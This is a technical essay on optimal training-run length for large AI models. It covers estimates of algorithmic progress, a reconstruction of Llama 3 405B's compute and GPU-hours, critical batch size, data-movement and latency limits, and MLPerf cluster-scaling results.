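Epoch AI carried the uncertainty in both rates through the formula and got an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. People often round the central figure to nine months and treat it as the longest a training run should sensibly last.

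Epoch AI left budgets out of this calculation, reasoning that developers can add newly bought chips during a run. But the case added in 2026 shows that if the algorithm stays fixed, budget growth shortens the best run even when chips can be added at any time. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page estimated that training costs were growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x. With those rates and 3x a year for algorithms, the simple formula gives 8.0 months and the fixed-algorithm condition gives 6.1. So nine months is on the long side even if one accepts the model and its estimate of algorithmic progress.

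### How fast do algorithms improve?

The 2025 update puts algorithmic progress at 3x a year, nearly four fifths of the combined rate, so an error in that figure matters far more than an error about chips. Sevilla and colleagues had already called algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that sources still disagree about its rate by an order of magnitude.

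Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The 3x figure matches the central estimate in a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho, who co-authored the 2022 model, and others. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists that estimate with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, recalculated on newer data. Using this interval instead of Epoch AI's 2x to 6x, with chips at 1.35x, would widen the range of best run lengths to between 2.7 and 17 months.

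Newer estimates based on recent models tend to be higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each capability level fell. The median trend was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. Its overall forecast for the next year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found 1x to 50x within three model families, and about 9x among the models with the best algorithms of their time. Ho's best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says it might change from day to day.

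People who look at individual improvements get much lower numbers. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used the records of a public contest in which entrants train a small GPT-2-type model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. He estimated 1.6x a year with the data and model size held fixed, and about 2.2x when he allowed for better use of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm after the switch to the Transformer, today's standard architecture, add up to less than 10x since 2018, or around 1.3x a year.

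With chips at 1.35x a year throughout, these estimates give very different best lengths.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 1.3x | 21 months |
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 16 months |
| Gundlach, with data | 2.2x | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 3x | 8.6 months |
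| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9x | 4.8 months |
| Ho, best guess | 10x | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20x | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 2.7 months |

The estimates at the bottom would almost make three-month runs optimal, but they probably don't belong in this model. They measure how quickly later developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. Part of that speed comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A developer building the largest model so far usually has no larger model to learn from, so it gains less from waiting than these figures suggest.

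It is also unclear whether waiting produces the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers alongside LSTMs, the architecture they replaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In their extrapolation to the scale of 2023, the switch to Transformers and the better balance between model size and training data published in 2022 together accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a log scale.

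*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates the consequence by supposing that Transformers' advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and that nobody improved any algorithm in between. The usual method would still record a tenfold gain, or about 40% a year for seven years. A developer who already uses a Transformer would get that gain by spending more on compute, not by waiting. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, the model should assume slower algorithmic progress, which would make the optimal run longer. The evidence for this is thin, however, because, as Ho points out, the experiments used at most 1e18 FLOP and the conclusions concern runs of 1e23.

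Adding separate rates for chips and algorithms also risks counting the same gain twice. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year, but he included ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Some of those gains may come from using a new chip's faster low-precision arithmetic, which the rate for chips already covers.

One way to avoid the problem is to measure the fall in total cost directly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. The cost fell 2.5x a year from all causes together, which gives r = 0.91 and a best run length of 13 months. Nanochat is tiny and only matches an old model, so the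 figure may not apply to frontier models, but it doesn't depend on sorting improvements into categories.

None of these numbers is very reliable. For a developer at the frontier, a range of 2x to 10x a year seems more appropriate than a single value. The best run length is then between 12 months (at 2x) and 4.6 months (at 10x).

### How flat the optimum is

Missing the best length by a few months costs little. Dividing T × exp(−r × T) by its value at the optimum gives the share of the best possible result that a run of any other length achieves:

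share = (T / T*) × exp(1 − T / T*)

where T* is the best length. The result is in effective compute, meaning operations weighted by the quality of the chosen algorithm. For T* = 8.6 months, the shares are as follows.

| Run length | Share of the best effective compute |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |
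| 36 months | 17% |

Any run of about 5 to 13 months comes within 10% of the optimum. Losses grow outside that range. A three-year run, which would look attractive based on the number of chips alone, achieves only a sixth of what was possible with the same budget.

A three-month run gets about a third less effective compute than the best run. It starts 5.6 months later, when chips and algorithms together are 1.92 times as good, but it lasts only 35% as long, so it gets 1.92 × 0.35 = 0.67 times as much. To make up the difference, the developer would have to spend about 50% more on chips or postpone the deadline by 3.4 months.

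The model therefore gives an upper limit on run length. It explains why nobody should plan a run of several years, but a developer who followed it exactly would train for considerably longer than three months. This conclusion is weaker if algorithms improve by 10x a year, because a three-month run then reaches 92% of the best result. If they improve by 3x a year or less, something other than the model must explain why developers choose short runs.

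### Do the assumptions hold?

The fixed deadline looks like the least realistic assumption, since developers often postpone releases. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, and that the company releasing the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will be the one whose run came closest to the best length. Competition would then favor the right length even if nobody calculated it. But the curve is too flat for this to work well. A company that trains for six months instead of 8.6 falls behind by only 6%, which a difference in budgets can easily outweigh. The 2023 critique also found that developers' past hardware choices did not fit the idea that they maximize compute per dollar.

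A better defence is that the result doesn't depend on a deadline. Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the amount of work instead and got the same answer. At the 2025 rates, a run that would take 24 months if it started today should start 8.8 months from now, when it would take 8.6 months and finish 6.6 months sooner. A developer who also values an early release for its own sake will train for less time than the model suggests, which is consistent with treating 1/r as the maximum run length.

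Hardware progress is also uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance buyers got per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over the market. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the best run length would be 10.4 months at the slower rate and 6.7 months at the faster one.

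That fits the 2022 report's reply, in which Sevilla and colleagues expected jumps in hardware to change the answer by a few months at most. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* raises a more basic objection. New chips come out every one to two years, so a developer deciding whether to start in March or May will usually buy the same chips either way and gain no hardware advantage by waiting. This is a serious problem for the 3.6-year figure, which depends entirely on chips improving. It matters less for the 2025 update, where removing chip improvement raises the result from 8.6 months to 10.9.

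The exact timing of progress is also uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues did not model this uncertainty, but they concluded that their estimates were probably too high, based on the idea from portfolio theory that investors who are unsure about the future should avoid tying up money for long. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the critique's author that they don't plan around future hardware because the jumps are too hard to forecast.

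Assuming that the recipe stays fixed during a run may make the best run length look too short. If developers could adopt every new algorithm mid-run, waiting to start would bring only better chips. With chips improving 1.49x a year, the best run would then last two and a half years. If developers could adopt half of the algorithmic progress (on a log scale), it would last about 13 months. The paper's brief defence of the assumption is that the recipe "might be more or less fixed at the beginning of training".

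This is plausible for changes to the architecture, because the parameters trained so far fit the old design. It is less convincing for training data, which a developer can change at any point, or for methods applied only after pre-training. The EleutherAI members said that new techniques sometimes lengthen runs because developers switch to them midway. They also claimed, secondhand, that OpenAI prolonged GPT-4's training run by changing its hardware partway through.

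The result for short runs depends most on the assumption that the developer buys the chips and that they are worth nothing afterwards. A developer who rents chips pays only for the hours used, so a dollar buys the same number of operations whether the run is long or short. The factor T then drops out of the formula, leaving exp(−r × T), which is largest when T is as small as possible. Under the 2025 rates, a three-month run on rented chips yields 1.9 times as much effective compute per dollar as an 8.6-month run. On chips bought for the run, it yields only two thirds as much.

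Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model probably does not apply to a developer who rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity. They did not study renting in depth because they focused on the largest runs, which companies such as Google and Meta usually do on their own hardware. But as noted in the 2023 critique, a company that owns its chips can keep using them after the run or rent them to others, so only part of their price should count toward the run's cost. An owner with plenty of other work for the cluster is therefore in nearly the same position as a renter.

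In that case 1/r is still an upper limit on run length, but it is no longer the best length, and the model gives no lower limit. Runs don't shrink to a few days because a developer can get only so many chips and keep only so many busy on one job. At the MFU and goodput of the earlier example, 1e26 FLOP in one week would take about 464,000 H100s. That is nearly a third of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the largest known AI data center, and utilization would probably fall well before a single run reached that size.

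## Llama 3 in 2024: checking the equation against a documented run

Meta published nearly every term of the sizing equation for Llama 3 405B, the largest language model it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the parameters, tokens, chips, utilization and goodput. Meta did not publish the run length, but it reported the GPU-hours, which can be used to check a calculated length.

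The training compute follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta gives the same number, almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. Epoch AI also lists 3.8e25 and rates it "High-precision". All three figures almost certainly come from the same multiplication, so their agreement shows how Meta counts operations but is not independent evidence for the total.

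### From a budget to a model

Meta fixed the compute budget first and then worked out how to divide it between parameters and tokens. Its researchers trained small models, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes, fitted a parabola to the resulting losses and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a curve through the best token counts,

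tokens = A × C^α

with α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, and extended it to 3.8e25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest experiment. The result was a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

The published coefficients do not reproduce that result. Putting 3.8e25 into the formula gives 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model of about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.538 gives the 16.55 trillion, so Meta probably cut off the later digits. Because C is so large, a small change in the exponent greatly changes the token count, and anyone who uses the formula with the printed values will get a model about 50% larger than Meta's. The recommended model size and token count also come to 4.0e25 FLOP by the rule of six, about 5% over the budget.

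Meta did not need to hit the recommendation exactly, because the parabolas became flatter as budgets grew. A slightly larger model trained on slightly less text would do about as well, which left room to fit the model to the cluster. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) explains that Meta's engineers cut the design from 128 layers to 126 because the GPUs holding the first and last layers also had to handle the vocabulary, and were running short of memory or slowing down the others. The change removed about 6 billion parameters. In tests on a scaled-down model, it raised throughput by 6.5%. It also freed enough memory to stop recomputing activations, which brought the total gain to 17.5%.

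### Why utilization fell from 43% to 38%

Meta reports the speed of the run in three configurations, all on H100s and all with about 16 million tokens per batch.

| GPUs | Sequence length (tokens) | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

The percentages refer to the dense 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. Dividing 400 by 989 gives 40.4%, so Meta must have rounded one of the two figures. These percentages are ordinary for a large dense model on this chip. Narayanan, who led the Megatron-LM paper, reports in lecture slides about 405 teraFLOP/s, or 41% of peak, for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 GPUs.

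The drop from 43% to 41% comes from dividing the same batch among twice as many GPUs. Each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, arranged as a pipeline of 16 stages with eight GPUs each. Every stage held some of the layers and passed its results to the next. At the start of each training step, the later stages wait for the first sequence to reach them, and at the end, the stages that finish early wait for the rest. This waiting takes up a smaller share of the step when each copy processes more sequences. Doubling the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs raised the number of copies from 64 to 128, which cut the number of sequences each copy processed per step from 32 to 16.

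Chu and colleagues measured the waiting time at 5% of computing time in the first case and 12% in the second. If nothing else had changed, the rate per GPU would have fallen from 430 to 430 × 1.05 / 1.12, or about 403 teraFLOP/s. Meta observed almost exactly that rate, so pipeline waiting explains nearly the whole loss. Doubling the GPUs still made training 1.86 times as fast.

Long contexts caused the next drop. Near the end of pre-training, Meta lengthened the sequences in six stages from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens so that the model could handle long documents. At the final length, a batch of 16 million tokens contains only 128 sequences, one for each copy of the model. With a single sequence in a 16-stage pipeline, each stage is idle most of the time. Meta therefore cut the number of copies to eight, assigned 16 times as many GPUs to each, and split every sequence into parts. Those GPUs had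 to exchange data in every layer because tokens in one part attend to tokens in the others.

In profiles of long-context jobs on about 8,000 GPUs, the exchange took 7.64% of the time. GPUs spent two thirds of that time waiting for the slowest one. Tokens could attend only to tokens in the same document, so a GPU with part of a long document had more to compute than one with several short documents. The slowest GPU computed for 1.44 times as long as the fastest.

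Tokens processed per second probably fell by much more than the 5% drop in each GPU's rate of operations, because attention at this length can take more operations than all the parameters together. By the formula of Narayanan and colleagues, attention adds 131,072 / (6 × 16,384), or 133%, to the operations for the parameters, although restricting attention to earlier tokens of the same document removes much of this.

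### Predicting the run length

The middle row of the table is the best single guess for the run as a whole. At that speed, the 405B model takes

3.8e25 / (16,384 × 400e12) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

Meta also reports more than 90% "effective training time", a measure close to goodput. At exactly 90%, the run would take about 75 days.

The run lasted longer than the 54 days that many accounts give. That figure is the length of a "54-day snapshot period" of pre-training, and Meta's team classified the causes of 466 interruptions in that period. Jordan, in a blog post on distributed training, writes that Meta used 16,000 H100s "to train the model in 54 days", and Notebookcheck, a technology news site, puts pre-training at "over 54 days".

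By the equation, the run could not have finished in 54 days. Even without interruption, 16,384 GPUs at 400 teraFLOP/s each would have completed only four fifths of the operations in that time. Finishing would have required an average of 497 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 50% of peak, including interruptions, but the most Meta reports while training was running is 43%. Meta's engineers also describe the run as lasting months. *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) uses the phrase "over a period of months", and Chu and colleagues write "several months".

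Jordan's post also uses the H100's sparse rate, 1,979 teraFLOP/s, as the chip's peak, which may have hidden the mistake in the 54-day figure. A 54-day run needs a utilization of only about 26% against that peak, which looks unremarkable, but about 51% against the dense peak, which might have prompted a second look at the run length.

### Checking against the GPU-hours

The model card on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, 7.0 million for the 70B model and 1.46 million for the 8B model, or 39.3 million in total. Notebookcheck attributes all 39.3 million hours to the 405B model, which would mean 16,384 GPUs running for 100 days.

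With the right figure, the run length is

30.84e6 / 16,384 ≈ 1,882 hours, or 78 days

The predicted 75 days was about 5% too short. Dividing the compute by the GPU-hours gives an average of 342 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of peak. That 35% is the run's value of u × g, and a planner would want this number because it includes every loss that counted toward the GPU-hours.

An outsider who had only the GPU-hours and applied Epoch AI's usual utilization range of 30–50% would have estimated between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 FLOP. The true figure is near the bottom of that range. Using 40%, which is very close to Meta's own MFU, would have given an estimate 16% too high.

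The gap between 40.4% and 35% utilization amounts to 4.4 million GPU-hours. At 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 3.8e25 FLOP takes 26.4 million GPU-hours, and 90% goodput raises that to 29.3 million. The remaining 1.5 million GPU-hours of the gap could have several causes.

The rule of six omits attention, while measured rates usually include it. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for this model count 2.17e16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. The rule gives 1.99e16, which is 8% less. If Meta's 400 teraFLOP/s includes attention as NVIDIA counts it, the compute must include it too, which brings it to 4.1e25 FLOP, or 28.7 million GPU-hours. Dividing that by the reported total GPU-hours gives a goodput of 93%, consistent with Meta's "higher than 90%". If Meta counted only the attention that its masks allow, the correction would be smaller.

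Another possible cause is the long-context stage, which used about 800 billion tokens. If these came after the 15.6 trillion, as Meta's description can be read to mean, they add at least 1.4 million GPU-hours at 380 teraFLOP/s, and the implied goodput is 90% even without the attention correction. The two explanations cannot both hold in full, because together they would bring the total to at least 30.1 million GPU-hours and leave barely 2% for failures, on a cluster where maintenance alone interrupted the job at least once a day.

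The table compares these readings.

| What the calculation includes | GPU-hours without stoppages | Implied goodput |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion tokens, rule of six | 26.4 million | 86% |
| The same, plus 800 billion long-context tokens | 27.8 million | 90% |
| 15.6 trillion tokens, attention counted as by NVIDIA | 28.7 million | 93% |
| Attention and the extra tokens | at least 30.1 million | at least 98% |

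Work outside the final run may also account for some of the hours. The model card defines them as the total GPU time "required for training each model", and it is unclear whether that includes fine-tuning. The small experiments used to choose the model's size probably added few hours, because even one with the largest budget, 1e22 FLOP, would take only about 7,000 GPU-hours at the main run's speed.

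The smaller models give some reason to suspect that the GPU-hours cover more than pre-training. With 15 trillion tokens each, the 70B model's hours imply an average of 25% of peak, and the 8B model's only 14%. Attention makes up a larger share of the work in narrower models, but not by enough to explain this. Either these models ran far less efficiently than the largest one, or their hours include other work, in which case the 405B figure probably does too. It is safer for an outside analyst not to apply one model's utilization figure to another, even within a family. Assuming 35% for the 8B model would have overstated its compute by a factor of 2.5.

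### Why 78 days is a minimum

The 78-day figure assumes that all 16,384 GPUs worked for the whole run. Meta says only that it used "up to 16K", and Chu and colleagues report that the number of GPUs rose during pre-training along with the batch size. Using fewer GPUs for part of the run makes it take more days, but it cannot explain the low average utilization, since a smaller cluster uses fewer GPU-hours per day and was, if anything, slightly more efficient.

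The batch sizes give a hint of how much longer. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, because smaller batches made early training more stable. It doubled them after 252 million tokens and again after 2.87 trillion, 18% of the way through. Each copy of the model processes 16 sequences per batch with 8 million tokens on 8,192 GPUs, the same number as with 16 million tokens on 16,384 GPUs. If Meta used 8,192 GPUs until the second doubling and 16,384 from then on, the GPU-hours would spread over about 93 days, 29 on the smaller cluster and 64 on the larger.

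The run could have lasted longer than 78 days, because the table of configurations shows that Meta also used 8,192 GPUs with the full 16-million-token batch for an undisclosed period. If the whole run had used 8,192 GPUs, it would have lasted 157 days. Around three months seems most likely, and it fits the engineers' "several months" better than 78 days does.

### The same model in 180 days or in 30

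If u × g had stayed at 35%, the number of H100s needed would be the total GPU-hours divided by the run length.

| Run length | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 42,800 |
| 52 days | 24,600 |
| 78 days | 16,400 |
| 180 days | 7,100 |

The 180-day version is more plausible. With the same batch, each copy of the model would process more than 32 sequences per step, so MFU should be at least the 43% that Meta measured on 8,192 GPUs. At 43%, about 6,600 H100s might be enough. Memory is a possible obstacle, because 7,100 H100s have only about 570 terabytes and Meta says the model and its activations need more than 700. However, 700 terabytes cannot be a strict minimum, since Meta's own 8,192 GPUs had only 655.

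A 30-day run would have needed a different training setup. The 42,800 GPUs would hold about 334 copies of the model, and a batch of 2,048 sequences would give each copy only about six, too few to keep 16 stages busy. With so few sequences per copy, adding copies hardly shortens a step, because every sequence still has to pass through all 126 layers in order. On 16,384 GPUs, each copy already had the minimum of 16 sequences, and more copies could have saved little more than the 12% waiting time. This may be one reason why Meta left a third of its cluster of about 24,600 GPUs out of the run, although Meta doesn't explain the choice.

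To keep utilization constant on the larger cluster, Meta would have had to increase the batch to more than 40 million tokens, and the model might have learned less from each token. The early phase would have been harder still. At 8 million tokens per batch, the first 2.87 trillion tokens take 25 days on 8,192 GPUs even without interruptions, which leaves five days for the other 82% of the text. Meta could instead have split each sequence among more GPUs, as it did for long contexts, but that adds communication in every layer. Goodput would also have fallen on a cluster 2.6 times as large. The 42,800 figure is therefore a lower bound, and with Meta's actual batch sizes and method of dividing the model, no number of H100s would have finished the run in 30 days.

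## How far more chips can replace more months

The sizing equation treats chips and days as interchangeable, so it gives a chip count for a run of any length, even one hour. In practice, every run has a minimum length, because beyond some cluster size, extra chips mostly wait for each other or do work that barely improves the model. With the batch sizes Meta used, Llama 3 405B could not have been trained in 30 days on any number of H100s.

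### Updates happen one after another

Each update uses one batch of text and starts from the parameters that the previous update produced, so a cluster cannot work on two updates at once. At 16 million tokens per batch, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens take 975,000 updates. (Smaller batches early on brought the real number to about 1.15 million.) On 16,384 GPUs at 400 teraFLOP/s each, one update takes

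16e6 × 6 × 405e9 / (16,384 × 400e12) ≈ 5.9 seconds

A cluster would have 2.7 seconds per update to finish 975,000 updates in 30 days, and 0.6 seconds to finish them in a week. A developer with more chips can either make each update faster or enlarge the batch so that the run needs fewer updates. Making updates faster requires dividing the same batch among more GPUs, which lowered utilization in Meta's run. A larger batch keeps the GPUs busy, but the model may then need more text to reach the same performance.

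### The critical batch size

A batch is a sample of the training data, and the update computed from it estimates the best direction to move the parameters. More tokens make the estimate more accurate, until it is accurate enough that further tokens add little. The batch size at which this happens is called the critical batch size.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues gave the idea a simple form in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). In their model, the progress from one update with a batch of b tokens is

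progress = maximum progress / (1 + b_noise / b)

where b_noise, the noise scale, measures how much the ideal update varies from one example to the next. If b_noise stays constant, a run needs (1 + b_noise / b) times the minimum number of updates and (1 + b / b_noise) times the minimum number of tokens.

| Batch size | Updates needed (minimum = 1) | Tokens needed (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of b_noise | 5 | 1.25 |
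| Equal to b_noise | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × b_noise | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 × b_noise | 1.06 | 17 |

Extra tokens raise the training compute C and therefore the chip count. Suppose a developer whose batch equals b_noise quadruples both the batch and the cluster. Each update takes as long as before, but the number of updates needed falls only from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum. A 90-day run then takes 56 days and uses 2.5 times the compute.

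The formula is more useful for its shape than for choosing a batch size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out that it assumes a simpler update rule than the one used to train language models. They measured the critical batch size directly on open OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. Starting from saved copies of each model, they trained for two billion tokens at different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The noise scale underestimated this batch size by several orders of magnitude.

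In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, they reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates. They chose their cut-off for a worse loss arbitrarily, so the exact plateau is less certain than the shape of the curve.

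Zhang and colleagues had found in 2024 that the critical batch depends mainly on the total amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fit as

critical batch = 22.91 × tokens^0.47

For the 600 billion tokens of the OLMo experiments, the fit gives a critical batch of 8 million tokens, about half what Merrill and colleagues measured. The two results agree reasonably well for such different methods, but they lead to different conclusions for larger runs. For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, the fit gives 36 million, more than twice Meta's largest batch and close to the 40 million that a 30-day run would have required. If the critical batch instead stays near the measured 17 million, Meta's largest batch was already at the limit. Both results come from much smaller runs than Llama 3's.

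Even if the fit holds, larger runs need more updates. Training on ten times as much text allows a batch about three times as large, so the run needs 3.4 times as many updates. Keeping the run length the same would require each update to be 3.4 times as fast, even though the model is usually larger too.

### The cost of moving data

Making updates faster means giving each GPU a smaller piece of work, and smaller pieces need more data movement per operation. The number of operations needed to multiply two square matrices grows with the cube of their width, while the amount of data moved grows with the square. An H100 can perform about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so matrices must be roughly 900 numbers wide to keep it busy. Moving data between GPUs is even slower.

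Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated how large a run can become before these transfers reduce GPU utilization. They simplified the model to a stack of matrix multiplications and wrote a simulator that searches for ways to divide the work among GPUs. They assumed a three-month run and 20 training tokens per parameter, and counted utilization as reduced once it fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

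Dense models on H100s reached that point at about 2e28 FLOP, over 40 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3, and sparse models reached it at 7e28. For dense models on the older A100, the figure was higher, at 3e28, because the A100's links are faster relative to its arithmetic.

Adding GPUs and links can overcome limited bandwidth, at the price of lower utilization. Latency, the delay that even the smallest operation incurs, sets a firmer limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100 and allowed 9 microseconds to include the network. A model with 100 blocks, each with two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass by their count, then needs at least

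100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

per update, however many GPUs share the work. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such updates. With 4 million tokens in each, the run could cover 8.8e15 tokens, enough for a model of 440 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The rule of six gives a total of about 2e31 FLOP, beyond which a three-month run is impossible.

Latency is far from limiting current runs. For Llama 3, with 126 layers and 975,000 updates, the same calculation gives a minimum training time of 74 minutes.

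### From a maximum size to a minimum length

These limits on compute also limit how short a run can be. In a run twice as long, the cluster can make twice as many updates and process twice as much text. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the model can also be twice as large, so the maximum compute is four times as high. The shortest possible run therefore grows with the square root of the compute. The next table applies this rule to the H100 figures for dense models, treating the ratio of batch size to number of layers as constant.

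| Training compute | Utilization falls in runs shorter than | No run can be shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 6 days | 5 hours |
| 1e27 FLOP | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 1e28 FLOP | 65 days | 2 days |
| 1e29 FLOP | 200 days | 6 days |

This estimate implies that a developer could train a 1e26 FLOP model in a week on the 464,000 H100s calculated earlier and lose little utilization, which is almost certainly too optimistic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ignore hardware failures, assume evenly loaded experts and always use the best arrangement the simulator finds. They also allow pipeline schedules with no idle time.

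The same rule would put the threshold for Llama 3 at four days, although Meta's setup couldn't have finished in 30 days. Better software could close part of that gap. But Meta also trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the assumed ratio, and a smaller model trained on more text needs more updates, with less work to divide among GPUs in each one.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their simple formulas accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude of compute. Because the minimum run length depends on the square root of compute, a tenfold error in compute changes it by a factor of about three, so an estimate of 6 days could be anywhere from 2 to 20 days.

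### What would move the limits

Faster links and lower latency help much more together than separately. The batch size matters even more.

| Change from the H100 baseline | Compute at which utilization falls (dense models) |
|---|---|
| None | 2e28 FLOP |
| Latency ten times lower | 1e29 FLOP |
| All GPUs linked as fast as those within one server | 4e29 FLOP |
| Both hardware changes | 5e31 FLOP |
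| Batch size grows with compute^0.33 instead of compute^(1/6) | 3e33 FLOP |

Hardware has moved some way in this direction, since NVIDIA now joins 72 GPUs with the fast links that used to connect eight. The limit on compute also grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so wider, shallower models would help if they learn as well as deep ones.

The last row relies on a 2024 result from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic. The fit by Zhang and colleagues falls in between. At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so under this fit the critical batch would grow with compute^0.24. At 2e28 FLOP, the critical batch would be about 136 million tokens, five times the baseline assumption of 27 million, and the threshold would rise at least 25-fold. If the critical batch instead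 levels off at 17 million tokens, the threshold would be about half the baseline. The critical batch size therefore adds more uncertainty than the speed of any future network.

### Falling utilization and the chip count

When utilization u depends on cluster size n, a planner can't choose u first and then solve for n. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to n^(1/3) or n^(1/4) when bandwidth is the bottleneck.

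A run of 2e28 FLOP, 200 times the earlier example, needs 7.2 million H100s for 90 days at an MFU of 40% and a goodput of 90%. To finish in 45 days, the developer would need 14.4 million H100s by the ordinary equation. But if the bottleneck begins at exactly 7.2 million, MFU at 14.4 million is 40% / 2^(1/3), or about 32%, so the run needs 18.2 million. At 18.2 million, MFU falls to 29%, and the count has to rise again. It settles at 20.4 million H100s and an MFU of 28%.

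The planner can skip the repetition. If utilization falls with n^(1/3), total speed grows only with n^(2/3), and the number of chips is

n = n₀ × (T₀ / T)^(3/2)

where n₀ and T₀ are the cluster size and run length at which the bottleneck begins. With n^(1/4), the exponent is 4/3 instead.

| Run length | Constant MFU | MFU falls with n^(1/4) | MFU falls with n^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
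| 45 days | 14.4 million | 18.2 million | 20.4 million |
| 30 days | 21.7 million | 31.3 million | 37.5 million |

In the last column, the 45-day run uses 41% more chip-days than the 90-day run, and the 30-day run uses 73% more. Goodput would also fall on the larger clusters, which would raise the chip counts further. When latency is the bottleneck, utilization is inversely proportional to n, so doubling the chips halves each chip's throughput and does not shorten the run.

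### Benchmark results

MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Comparing results for the same job on clusters of different sizes shows how much adding chips shortens training in practice.

One of the most useful series of training times comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which trained DeepSeek-V3, a large sparse model, on NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs (MLCommons, *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, 2026).

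| GPUs | Minutes | Speedup from the last doubling | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | – | 11,300 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 | 12,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53 | 16,500 |

Four times as many GPUs made training only 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 69%, though CoreWeave calls this scaling "near-linear". The second doubling was much less effective than the first. On the older GB200, going from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs made training just 1.31 times as fast, based on times listed by Wccftech, a hardware news site.

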